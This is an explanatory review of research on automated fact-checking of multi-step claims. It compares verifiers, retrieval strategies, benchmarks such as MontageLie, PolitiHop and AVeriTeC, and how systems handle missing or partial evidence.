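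Negation is difficult even for people. In the proofs that Ansari and Liza studied, one premise was that a Harry Styles song was not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it was neither, but the premise rules out only both being true together. Negative claims can also need more evidence than positive ones. To support "None of Acme's founders was born in France", a verifier needs the birthplace of every founder and some evidence that there were no others. Refuting a claim can take several steps too. If Alder were in Belgium, no single passage would contradict the original claim.

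Classifiers can also accept a passage because it resembles the claim. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022) gives an example in which a number modifier, such as "more than", is removed from the evidence. Human annotators judged the remaining evidence insufficient to support the claim, but two models still accepted it. Shared words don't always mislead a model, however. Ostrowski and colleagues replaced the irrelevant sentences in their test articles with sentences from other articles that mentioned the same people or organisations, and their multi-step model did about as well as before.

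### True claims that mislead together

The Acme check rejects a true claim. A check can also accept a false answer if every atomic claim in it is true but the answer combines them incorrectly.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows that a biography can be false even when each of its claims passes a separate check. Wikipedia has articles on two people called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote a biography of a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. FActScore, which checks each atomic claim separately against Wikipedia, gave the biography 100% because each claim was true of one of the two men.

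To see how common such mergers are, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave language models the five best-matching passages for each name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models using both ordinary FActScore and D-FActScore. For D-FActScore, they grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, matched each group to one Wikipedia article, and checked the group against that article alone.

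| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would recognise | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Changing the method reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which helped keep each claim accurate but not the biography as a whole. ChatGPT usually made clear that it was describing several people. The models date from 2023 and every name was deliberately ambiguous, so the table is weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake with ordinary names.

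D-FActScore handles only confusion between people. Chiang and Lee point out that it would miss the error in a sentence such as "Because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the population of Tokyo is about 14 million." Both facts are true but the "because" is false, and splitting the sentence into two atomic claims removes the "because".

The order in which events are told can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with another man. If the outing is told first, it appears to have provoked the violence, although each event happened.

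Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 such cases, made from summaries of novels and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, presenting each as happening after the last. Zheng and colleagues controlled the difficulty with the share of event pairs that ended up in the wrong order:

$$D = \frac{\text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

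Here *n* is the number of events. Six events form 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives *D* = 1/15, or about 0.07. The hardest false summaries have a *D* between 0.05 and 0.15, and the easiest have a *D* between 0.80 and 0.90. Annotators read 200 of the false summaries and judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of those at each level.

An evaluator passes the test if it scores the faithful summary higher than the reordered one. AUC-ROC is the probability that it does so for a randomly chosen pair, and guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, and three methods that check sentence by sentence reached between 51.6% and 56.6%. The best existing evaluator was GPT-4o-mini, which reached 64.2% when it read the whole source and summary together.

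Zheng and colleagues also built DoveScore, an evaluator that takes order into account. It separates events from lasting facts, checks both, and multiplies the share of correct events by 1 − *D*, where *D* now compares their order in the summary with their order in the source. Suppose a summary contains six events and two lasting facts, all correct, but 40% of the event pairs are out of order. The events make up three quarters of the content, so DoveScore is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.70, while FActScore would be 1.00.

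DoveScore reached 65.3% on the benchmark, well above the other methods that split the text but only one point above asking the same model to read everything. On the hardest summaries, it did slightly worse than the model reading everything. Adding a step that checks order roughly makes up for the performance lost by splitting the text.

### How errors multiply

Errors accumulate over the steps of a chain just as they do over the parts of a split passage. If a verifier gets each step right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability

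$$p^n, \qquad \text{for example } 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

A verifier that is right on 90% of single steps completes only about two thirds of four-step chains without an error. To complete 90% of those chains without an error, it would need to be right on 97.4% of single steps.

Assuming that errors at different steps are independent is convenient but unrealistic. A verifier that confuses two people called Mira may get several steps in the same chain wrong, which concentrates its errors in fewer chains. If a verifier is right 90% of the time on each of four steps, it gets all four right in between 60% and 90% of chains, depending on how much the errors overlap.

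A verifier can also reach the right verdict after getting a step wrong. Suppose Mira was in fact born in Belgium, and the verifier mistakes the founder for someone born in Spain. It will still correctly return *refuted*. With only two to four possible labels, this will happen fairly often, so verdict accuracy overstates how reliably a verifier follows the steps.

### How many claims need several steps?

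Few claims in FEVER, the best-known dataset, need more than one sentence of evidence, but 75.2% of the claims in PolitiHop do. Ostrowski and colleagues built PolitiHop from 500 claims, mostly by politicians, that journalists at PolitiFact had investigated. Annotators read each PolitiFact article and marked sets of sentences that were sufficient for the verdict. The sets averaged between two and three sentences, and most articles had more than one set.

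A claim may need several sentences that are separate pieces of evidence rather than linked steps. Experiments on PolitiHop suggest that linking mattered less than one might expect. Ostrowski and colleagues compared BERT, which read each sentence separately with the claim, with Transformer-XH, which can pass information between sentences. When both were trained on PolitiHop alone, BERT had a macro-F1 of 44.8 on the test set and Transformer-XH had 43.3. The best results came from Transformer-XH after extra training on other PolitiFact articles, but neither model was clearly better overall. With 200 test claims, 149 of them false, a small advantage would be hard to detect.

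PolitiHop's claims come from public life. Lei and colleagues studied text written by language models, counting the steps in supported sentences that six models had each written from a given document. GPT-4o turned the document into a graph, with people and things as points and their relations as links, then picked out the links that a sentence depended on. The study took the number of connected links as the number of steps.

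| Steps | Describing data | Summarising news | Answering questions | MiniCheck's training claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 or more | 7.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

About half of the model-written sentences needed more than one step, and between 16% and 25% needed three or more. The last column shows the artificial claims, made from human-written documents, that helped train MiniCheck, and these are noticeably simpler. The counts probably exaggerate the difficulty because Lei and colleagues didn't split the sentences into atomic claims. "Mira founded Acme and lives in Paris" would count as two steps, although a verifier could check each half separately. Lei and colleagues also left out unsupported sentences, whose links may not exist in the document.

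All the steps in these sentences rely on a single document, so a verifier that reads the whole document at once can connect them. The maximum rule fails only when the necessary facts are in different documents, or in different pieces of a long document that a program has split.

### Where simple checks are enough

Some results suggest that a simple check is adequate for many ordinary claims. *MiniCheck* notes that its verifier could be given several documents at once, but that none of the ten datasets studied made this necessary. Its main model has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. This saving matters because checking every atomic claim in one short biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 runs of the verifier.

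*FactCG* compares GPT-4o with the simplest method, SummaC-ZS, which runs an entailment classifier on each sentence of a document and keeps the highest score for the claim. SummaC-ZS nearly matched GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on REVEAL, a set of single steps from language models' reasoning (86.3% against 86.5%), and on long answers to questions (81.9% against 83.6%). It was much less accurate than GPT-4o on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia whose evidence often spans several sentences (63.9% against 78.5%), and on the model-written sentences whose steps Lei and colleagues had counted (65.1% against 84.3%). Lei and colleagues adjusted the classifiers' thresholds for each dataset, which if anything made SummaC-ZS look better in these comparisons.

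A cheap classifier is therefore useful as a first pass. If one passage clearly contains the claim, the program can accept the claim. If no passage does, the program should show the verifier all the passages together before reporting that the claim lacks support. This order saves money, but the classifier may still accept a passage that merely resembles the claim.

### Teaching small verifiers to combine facts

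*MiniCheck* addresses this risk through its training data. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the claim only in combination, then a document containing both. For a matching negative example, GPT-4 wrote the document again with one of the two sentences left out. The two documents look much alike, so a model trained on such pairs can't succeed by matching words.

Lei and colleagues used the graphs for the same purpose. Their program picks a chain of three or four links from a document's graph, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the whole chain. GPT-4o then removes one link from the document, which makes the claim unsupported. The way each example is built determines its label, whereas MiniCheck's developers relied partly on GPT-4's judgement. Lei and colleagues also converted multi-step questions and answers from existing datasets into claims.

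Adding this material to MiniCheck's training data raised the average balanced accuracy over 11 datasets by between one and three points, depending on the base model. The best version reached 77.2%, against 75.9% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, though this lead was partly due to the adjusted thresholds. GPT-4o still did better on the model-written sentences, with 84.3% against 82.6%.

Lei and colleagues tested more directly whether verifiers detect missing evidence. They took supported claims from WiCE that need at least two sentences of evidence, removed one necessary sentence from each document, and ran the verifiers on both versions. The middle column of the table shows the share of claims that each verifier accepted with the full document, calculated from their published figures.

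| Verifier and base model | Accepted with the full document | Of these, rejected when a needed sentence was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, RoBERTa | 76% | 18% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 71% | 34% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 45% | 54% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 70% | 38% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 76% | 45% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 78% | 37% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 71% | 46% |

The verifier with the highest figure in the last column, 54%, also rejected 55% of the claims when given the full document, so its high figure partly reflects a general tendency to reject claims. With the other two base models, the graph-based data helped the verifier detect more of the gaps without making it much more likely to reject claims when the document was complete. But when a needed sentence was missing, these verifiers still accepted more than half of the claims they had accepted with the full document.

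### Do stronger language models solve the problem?

A language model can read all the passages together, so it doesn't need the maximum rule. One recent comparison seems to show a large benefit. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested an entailment classifier and three language models on 2,035 scientific claims. All four received the same five sentences per claim, but the classifier scored each sentence alone. Its macro-F1 was 0.32, compared with 0.64 for Mistral 7B, 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.79 for Qwen3 8B.

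Most of this gap has little to do with multi-step claims. The classifier's scores went through a rule that added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities over the five sentences, giving more weight to more relevant ones, and then compared only those two totals:

$$P_{\text{support}} = \frac{S_{\text{entailment}}}{S_{\text{entailment}} + S_{\text{contradiction}}}$$

The rule ignored the neutral probability and labelled a claim *supported* if entailment made up at least 52% of the rest. For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but entailment made up 55% of the remaining 3%, so the verdict was *supported*. The correct answer was *not enough evidence*. The rule got 978 of the 1,025 claims with that answer wrong.

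Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues chose the rule that ignores the neutral probability over the maximum rule because it scored higher on a development set, 0.72 against 0.65. That set contained no claims with too little evidence, so ignoring the neutral probability did not lower its score. The maximum rule would probably have handled the 97% case correctly.

The results on the two sources of claims confirm this. On SciFact, where the evidence settles every claim in the test, the classifier's accuracy was 74%, within the language models' range of 70% to 78%. On CliniFact, which supplied all the claims with too little evidence, the classifier's accuracy was 27%, while the language models' ranged from 79% to 84%. The comparison shows that a badly chosen rule can make a reasonable classifier very inaccurate, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of reading sentences together.

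Using the classifier to check Qwen3's verdicts didn't help either. The researchers tried accepting a verdict only when both models gave the same one, and otherwise returning *not enough evidence*. This rule corrected 11 of Qwen3's verdicts but overturned 133 that had been right.

MontageLie is a better test of what reading the whole text together can achieve, because no single sentence reveals the falsehood. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3's score rose slowly with model size, from 51% with 1.7 billion parameters to 59% with 8 billion and 63% with 32 billion. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 59%. Giving a model the whole text is evidently not enough if it doesn't work out the order of events.

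These studies used small or fairly old models. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning so that all three models would answer directly. Opinions based on earlier models have quickly become outdated. For example, Cao and colleagues considered language models too poor at reasoning to give verdicts, so they used Llama 2 to extract relations and a smaller network to produce the verdicts. The best models of 2026 may well make far fewer reading errors, but none of these experiments measures how many they still make.

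A better verifier can't fix every error made in splitting the answer or retrieving evidence. If a program splits an answer into atomic claims and drops the "because", even the strongest verifier will find each part true without checking the causal link. And if the search never returns the passage about Alder, a verifier can reach the right verdict on Acme only if it has already learned where Alder is. That may work for a large French city, but for a small town the verifier has to search again or return *not enough evidence*.

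## When a verdict is wrong, did the search fail or the reading?

A verdict can be wrong because the search missed the decisive passage, or because the verifier had the passage and misread it. Another search may fix the first problem, but it costs money and corrects nothing if the verifier already had the passage. Most methods for multi-step claims add planning or searching. Their developers usually report only the accuracy of the final verdict, so readers can't tell which problem the method solved.

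### Questions, programs and repeated searches

*QACHECK* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) checks a claim through a series of questions. For the claim that sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea, the questions are how deep the sea is and how far sunlight penetrates water. Before each question, a language model decides whether the answers so far settle the claim. If they don't, the model writes another question, a second component answers it, and a third discards the answer if it adds nothing useful. After at most five rounds, the system returns true or false, with no option for *not enough evidence*.

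In 2023 QACheck, which checks a claim by asking a series of questions, reached macro-F1 scores of 55.7, 54.7 and 52.4 on HoVer claims that need two, three and four steps. InstructGPT, the model behind most of its components, scored 56.5, 51.8 and 49.7 when asked about each claim directly. Asking the questions raised scores by about three points on the three- and four-step claims but didn't help on the two-step claims, and no score was far above the 50 expected from guessing. We can learn little about search from these results because the default version of QACheck doesn't search. InstructGPT answers each question from memory, and the system treats its answers as the evidence.

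*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (2023) introduced ProgramFC, in which a language model first writes a short program for checking the claim. Other models then carry out each line, for instance by answering a question or checking a simple statement. When the system was given the annotated evidence, this raised the F1 score on four-step HoVer claims by 14.9% compared with giving the same model the whole claim at once. The gain was 6.7% when the system had to find its own evidence.

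*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) combines searching and judging in one decision. At each step the model either gives a verdict or writes another search query, depending on how confident it is. On 559 claims, FIRE was about as accurate as three earlier systems, including SAFE. With GPT-4o-mini, its model calls cost 7.6 times less and its searches 16.5 times less than those of the other systems on average. Much of the saving came from claims for which the model never searched. On one of the three datasets, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its verdicts from memory.

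Forcing FIRE to search at least once or twice per claim roughly doubled its search costs on a development set without improving accuracy. The model also tended to repeat its queries despite instructions to look for something new, so the final version stops searching when two consecutive queries or results are nearly identical.

Search and reading caused similar numbers of errors among the 135 wrong verdicts that Xie and colleagues examined, and faults in the datasets caused more than either. Missing, insufficient or inaccurate evidence explained 30 of the errors. Faulty or overly strict reasoning explained 26, such as the rejection of a claim about "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the evidence called the game "Word-Cross Puzzle". In 20 cases the model's own knowledge was wrong or the claim needed specialist expertise, and in 15 the truth was debatable. The remaining 44 came from faults in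 the datasets, including a "claim" that consisted only of the name Elvis Presley.

Graph-assisted retrieval is an attempt to find the linking passages without several rounds of searching. A program extracts people, places and other entities from the collection in advance and records which passages connect them. It then starts from the entities in the claim, follows the connections, and adds the passages behind them to the search results. In the Acme case, the path from Acme through Mira to Alder would add the passage about Mira's birthplace, which doesn't mention Acme. (The graphs that Cao and colleagues build connect evidence that the system already has, so they help with reading rather than searching.)

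### One claim through a plan

A program can look up the two Black Sea answers in either order. For the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France, the order matters, because the program can't search for the founder's birthplace until it has the founder's name. Pavlíček and colleagues built a planner for such claims, in which each answer enters the next query. It would handle this one as follows:

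1. The model writes a plan with gaps: who founded Acme, where was *that person* born, and which country is *that place* in?
2. The program searches for the first question. The model proposes the answer "Mira" and quotes the sentence "Mira founded Acme". The program checks that the quotation really is in the source.
3. The program puts the name into the second query, "Where was Mira born?", and obtains "Alder" in the same way.
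4. It then asks "Which country is Alder in?" This query names Alder, which the original claim doesn't, so the search can find the missing passage.
5. The verifier reads the original claim with the three passages and returns *supported*.

If a quotation fails the check, the planner may reword the query, but it doesn't guess the answer. This protects against invented answers, though one failed step can stop the whole chain. A wrong answer can also come with a genuine quotation. If the first search found the founder of a different company called Acme, every later query would be about the wrong person.

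### Following the evidence from search to verdict

In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues published a study that separates failures of search from failures of reading. They checked 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (which were written to trip up fact-checking systems), and 100 from AVeriTeC. One fairly small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, did all the planning and verdicts. For each claim, the team recorded whether the annotated evidence was in the collection, whether the search found it, whether it reached the verifier, and what happened to the verdict afterwards.

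Every claim was checked under two conditions. In the first, the system searched a small store made only from annotated evidence: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search succeeds in a store that small, so the remaining errors must come from later steps. In the second, the system searched the full collections of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC.

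The team compared single-pass retrieval with four more elaborate methods. With a *sufficiency check*, the model reads the evidence set and can request up to two more searches. With a *question list*, it writes up to three questions, searches for each, and follows up on any that remain unanswered. The *planner* is the one described above. The *agent* chooses what to search for, which passages to read, and when to stop, within a limit of six searches.

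In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the small stores and the second for the full collections. The team didn't run the planner on the full collections.

| Search method | FEVER accuracy | FEVER 2.0 accuracy | AVeriTeC accuracy | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0% → 62.0% | 74.2% → 57.0% | 65.0% → 36.0% | about 1 → about 1 |
| Sufficiency check | 81.0% → 65.0% | 68.8% → 55.9% | 65.0% → 34.0% | 2.1–2.5 → 2.3–2.7 |
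| Question list | 81.0% → 63.0% | 69.9% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 37.0% | 4.4–4.6 → 4.6 |
| Planner | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 7.9–9.8 |
| Agent | 80.0% → 66.0% | 66.7% → 51.6% | 65.0% → 42.0% | 4.3–7.2 → 7.7–10.9 |

### When the evidence is easy to find

With the small stores, a single search gave the verifier all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The other 65 claims, which have no annotated evidence, are Wikipedia claims whose correct verdict is *not enough evidence*. The other methods therefore had almost no missing evidence to find, and they used between two and nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain in accuracy.

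The team also tried graph-assisted retrieval here. It gave the verifier the same passages as an ordinary embedding search with reranking, so its accuracy was the same. This is not evidence against graphs, because the store was too small for them to make a difference.

Some of the differences in the table, such as the sufficiency check's apparent five-point loss on FEVER 2.0, come from the verifier rather than the search. Across the three datasets, the sufficiency check and the question list together changed 22 verdicts from right to wrong or the reverse. In 21 of these cases, the verifier received exactly the same input as after a single search but gave a different answer, although its settings were supposed to make its answers repeatable.

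To measure this effect, Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single pass twice. The verifier received identical requests both times but changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. Seven changes made a correct verdict wrong, four made a wrong verdict correct, and the other nine didn't affect correctness. The server's reuse of stored computations may be the cause, but the team didn't establish this. They don't treat differences of up to four points between methods as evidence that one is better. Similar caution is useful when reading other studies that run each system once.

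The planner did worse, with losses of 14 to 23 points. Each plan, intermediate answer and quotation had to follow a strict format, and the model often broke it. About a fifth of the planner's claims ended in a technical failure, which the team counted as a wrong verdict. In every task where the planner itself failed, the verifier had still returned a verdict, but the team didn't count it. The result suggests that asking a small model for many structured replies in a row is risky, but it provides little evidence about whether planning would help a model that could follow the format.

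### The Labor Day error

With the small stores, the single pass gave the wrong verdict on 62 of the claims that had annotated evidence. The verifier had read the complete evidence for 56 of them. The most common error, made on 34 claims, was a final verdict of *not enough evidence* when the annotators had labelled the claim supported or refuted. The verifier had complete evidence for 33 of those 34 claims.

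One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The search found the annotated sentence, which describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. The verifier marked the sentence as refuting the claim and correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered *supported* in the verdict field.

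The system then applied its validation rules, which are automatic checks on the verifier's reply. One rule accepts a *supported* verdict only if the verifier has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. The verifier had marked none, so the rule changed the verdict to *not enough evidence*. The search had worked, but someone who saw only the final verdict would probably blame it and might spend money on more searching.

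Validation rules produced 18 of the 33 errors. Five followed the Labor Day pattern, and a rule that derived the verdict from the verifier's own marks on the passages would have given the right answer in all of them. In three more, the verifier reached the correct verdict but hadn't marked any single passage firmly enough, in two cases because it needed two passages together. Two errors came from a rule about conflicting evidence.

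The other eight came from a rule for claims that report what somebody said. A list of words such as "said" and "declared" triggers the rule, and the model then checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered the rule because "states" was mistaken for a verb. The rule also rejected a correct refutation of a claim that officials had declared the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County by 11 March 2020, although the evidence showed no confirmed cases that day.

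Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. They corrected five wrong verdicts, made ten correct ones wrong, and replaced nine wrong verdicts with other wrong ones. On the two Wikipedia datasets the effects roughly cancelled out, but on AVeriTeC the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, which is slightly worse than always answering "refuted"; without the rules, accuracy was slightly better than that baseline. A developer might still accept lower accuracy, because a correct verdict without an identifiable source is of limited use to a reader.

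In the remaining 15 errors, the verifier itself abstained, returning neither *supported* nor *refuted*. It often required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. Given a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, it did not conclude that the film isn't horror. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fake news site, but the verifier treated this as leaving open whether the event had happened. In other cases, it didn't take a simple step, such as dividing one number by another to check a percentage.

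Some of these abstentions are defensible, since a film can be both science fiction and horror. The detailed explanations are tentative because Claude, a language model, proposed them from the saved replies and no independent annotator checked them. The split between 15 abstentions and 18 changed verdicts is more reliable because it comes directly from the records.

Larger models had similar problems. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence sets for the 293 claims, 215 of which had the label *supported* or *refuted*. Depending on the model, between 17 and 82 of these ended as *not enough evidence*. The 9-billion-parameter model had the fewest, with 17, and a version with 122 billion parameters had 28. For eight of the ten models, a validation rule caught at least one reply in which the verdict contradicted the model's own marks on the passages. The team didn't check whether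 these evidence sets were complete, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

### When the evidence is hard to find

The single pass's accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC when it was run against the full collections. No search method recovered the loss. Even so, the Wikipedia results don't support the conclusion that search had become the main problem.

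On the two Wikipedia datasets, the verifier received complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any when the search covered all of Wikipedia, compared with 127 when it covered only the small stores. It still gave 101 correct verdicts on these claims in both conditions. Correct verdicts fell only on the 65 claims labelled *not enough evidence*, from 49 to 14. The small stores contained nothing on the subjects of 39 of these claims, which made abstaining easy. The full Wikipedia has pages about those subjects, and the verifier returned *supported* or *refuted* for 48 of the 65 claims. It may have read too much into related passages or found evidence that the annotators missed, but nobody checked.

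Failed search is a more plausible explanation for the errors on AVeriTeC. Of the 99 claims that cite web pages, only 39 had all their cited pages in the collection, and the single pass retrieved a passage from every cited page for six. But accuracy fell at least as much on those 39 claims (from 26 correct to 13) as on the 60 with a page missing (from 38 to 23). The small stores also contained the annotators' own answers, written with the verdict in mind, whereas the full collections contain ordinary web text. Some of the 29-point drop may reflect this harder reading.

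The next table classifies the errors the single pass made on claims with annotated evidence. For AVeriTeC in the full collections, "complete" means only that the verifier received a passage from each cited page, possibly the wrong one.

| What happened to the annotated evidence | Errors, small stores | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
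| Found, but left out of the evidence set | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete in the evidence set, verdict still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

These categories describe where the annotated evidence went missing, but the missing evidence may not be why the verdict was wrong. Another page may contain the same fact, and more than a third of the AVeriTeC claims with a missing page still received the right verdict.

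In the full collections, the single search pass failed to find complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, so the elaborate methods had evidence left to find. But the follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims per dataset. The question list changed the verifier's evidence for about four in five claims, which corrected 18 verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong.

When the team repeated these runs with a setup that made the model's answers more consistent, the sufficiency check corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong. The gain of one to four points is statistically borderline, and the check required more than twice as many model calls.

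The agent looked more promising on AVeriTeC, where it scored 42% against 36% for the single pass, although it retrieved complete evidence for fewer claims than the single pass on every dataset. Much of its advantage on FEVER and AVeriTeC came from claims that were neither supported nor refuted, so it may have been better at declining to call a claim true or false than at finding evidence. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single pass 55.7%. The uncertainty interval for the difference runs from 5.2 points worse for the agent to 2.1 points better, so a useful gain on Wikipedia is unlikely. The team didn't repeat the AVeriTeC comparison on new claims.

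### How far the result reaches

With about 100 claims per dataset, a method had to gain roughly eight to twelve more correct verdicts than it lost before the team could distinguish the gain from chance. They could easily have missed a real improvement of five points. They had also used the 293 claims while developing the system, and they don't know which methods this favoured.

All the planning and searching also depended on one 9-billion-parameter model. The comparison of ten larger and smaller verifiers didn't test whether any of them would search better. A stronger model might write better follow-up queries and make fewer format errors.

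A less obvious limitation is the type of claim tested. Developers built question lists and planners for multi-step claims, which are rare in FEVER. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't test HoVer, where later queries depend much more on earlier answers. Their result is good evidence against routinely adding searches to a system that checks ordinary claims, but weaker evidence about claims like the one about Acme.

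### Studies in which repeated search helped

Other researchers have found that searching again can help. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tian and colleagues in which a web-searching agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that an agent modelled on FIRE did better than a single search on AVeriTeC but not on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. On both datasets, the agent still did far worse than the verifier did with annotated evidence.

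Usmanova and colleagues also replaced retrieved evidence with annotated evidence for two Llama models on four datasets. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, and they concluded that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The gain is similar in size to the loss that Pavlíček and colleagues measured in the other direction. But annotated evidence also lacks the irrelevant passages that a search returns, so some of the gain may come from easier reading. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the annotated evidence a second or third search would find.

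The clearest case for repeated search comes from checking scientific claims. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 claims from expert databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, such as whether one protein activates another or whether a planet orbits a particular star. AI systems had to find the relevant papers and work out what the field had concluded. The table shows how often three of these systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the experts. ReAct is a general method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling a search tool.

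| Source of claims | One search, top five abstracts | ReAct | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNOR (protein interactions) | 66% | 78% | 75% |
| ConnectomeDB (cell signalling) | 48% | 70% | 50% |
| ExTRI (gene regulation) | 60% | 74% | 73% |
| NUBASE (nuclear states) | 13% | 18% | 8% |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive | 36% | 55% | 70% |

Weighted by the number of claims, agreement was about 47% with one search, 64% with ReAct and 55% with FIRE. The gains over one search are much larger than any in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, and several differences could explain this. The model here is far stronger. The evidence is scattered over the open scientific literature, and a single abstract often doesn't show the consensus. For three of the five sources, the team had also removed claims that a language model could judge from memory, so searching could help more.

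The comparison also favours repeated search in some ways. On the three biological sources, ReAct and FIRE could search a second database, PubMed, while the single search used only Semantic Scholar. On the exoplanet claims, all three systems used only Semantic Scholar, and the gains were still 19 and 34 points. However, all the correct labels are *supported* or *refuted*, so a system is never rewarded for abstaining, which is the behaviour that the Wikipedia results with the full collections depended on.

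Searching longer wasn't always better here either. Ai and colleagues used 200 of the claims to compare rules for when their system, ProClaim, should stop. Agreement was 77% when stopping depended on a small trained network's assessment of the evidence so far, and 65% when the system had to use all four permitted rounds. A random stopping signal reached about 70%, so perhaps half of the improvement came from not always using all four rounds.

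Ai and colleagues also tested reading separately from search. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the papers that ProClaim had found for the same 200 claims, in different forms. The model agreed with the experts on 65% of the claims when it read the abstracts, 70% when it read the full text where available, and 77% when it read short facts that a smaller model had extracted from the papers, each marked as supporting, refuting or neutral. The papers were the same each time, so preparing the evidence better raised agreement by up to 12 points without further searching.

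## What should a verifier do when the evidence is missing or partial?

More searching and better reading help only if somebody has published the evidence and the system can reach it. If the evidence still doesn't settle the claim after the search, the verifier can abstain, guess or sometimes treat the lack of evidence as a reason to reject the claim.

### Four ways evidence can fall short

Take the claim that Acme recalled 10,000 heaters in 2019 because they could catch fire. A search might leave the verifier in any of these positions:

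1. Nothing relevant turns up. The search returns an article about Acme's founder and a buyer's guide to heaters.
2. The evidence covers part of the claim. A notice from Acme confirms that it recalled 10,000 heaters in 2019 but gives no reason.
3. The evidence supports a weaker claim. A newspaper reports that Acme's heaters could catch fire and that the company was considering a recall.
4. A thorough search finds nothing where something should exist. Companies must report every recall to a public register, and the complete register for 2019 has no entry for Acme.

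The register justifies the label *refuted*. The correct label for the other evidence sets is *not enough evidence*, though a useful system would add more than the label. Given Acme's notice, it could report that only the reason is unconfirmed and search for evidence of it. The newspaper article is the most likely to mislead a verifier, because it contains most of the claim's words but does not quite confirm the claim.

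### When does finding nothing count against a claim?

A search that finds nothing is informative to the extent that it would have found something if the claim were true. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find support for a true claim. If the search never finds support for a false one, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

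If a claim starts at even odds, finding nothing in the recall register, where *d* might be 0.95, lowers its probability to about 5%. Finding nothing in a quick web search about a small company, where *d* might be 0.30, lowers it only to about 41%. A verifier could reasonably call the claim refuted after searching the register, but it would be reckless to do so after the web search.

Datasets and systems treat silence differently:

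| Dataset or system | Evidence is incomplete | Nothing relevant turns up |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, AVeriTeC | not enough evidence | not enough evidence |
| HoVer | not supported (also used for refuted claims) | not supported |
| FActScore, VeriScore | unsupported | unsupported |
| Ai and colleagues | uncertain | refuted, if the search was thorough |

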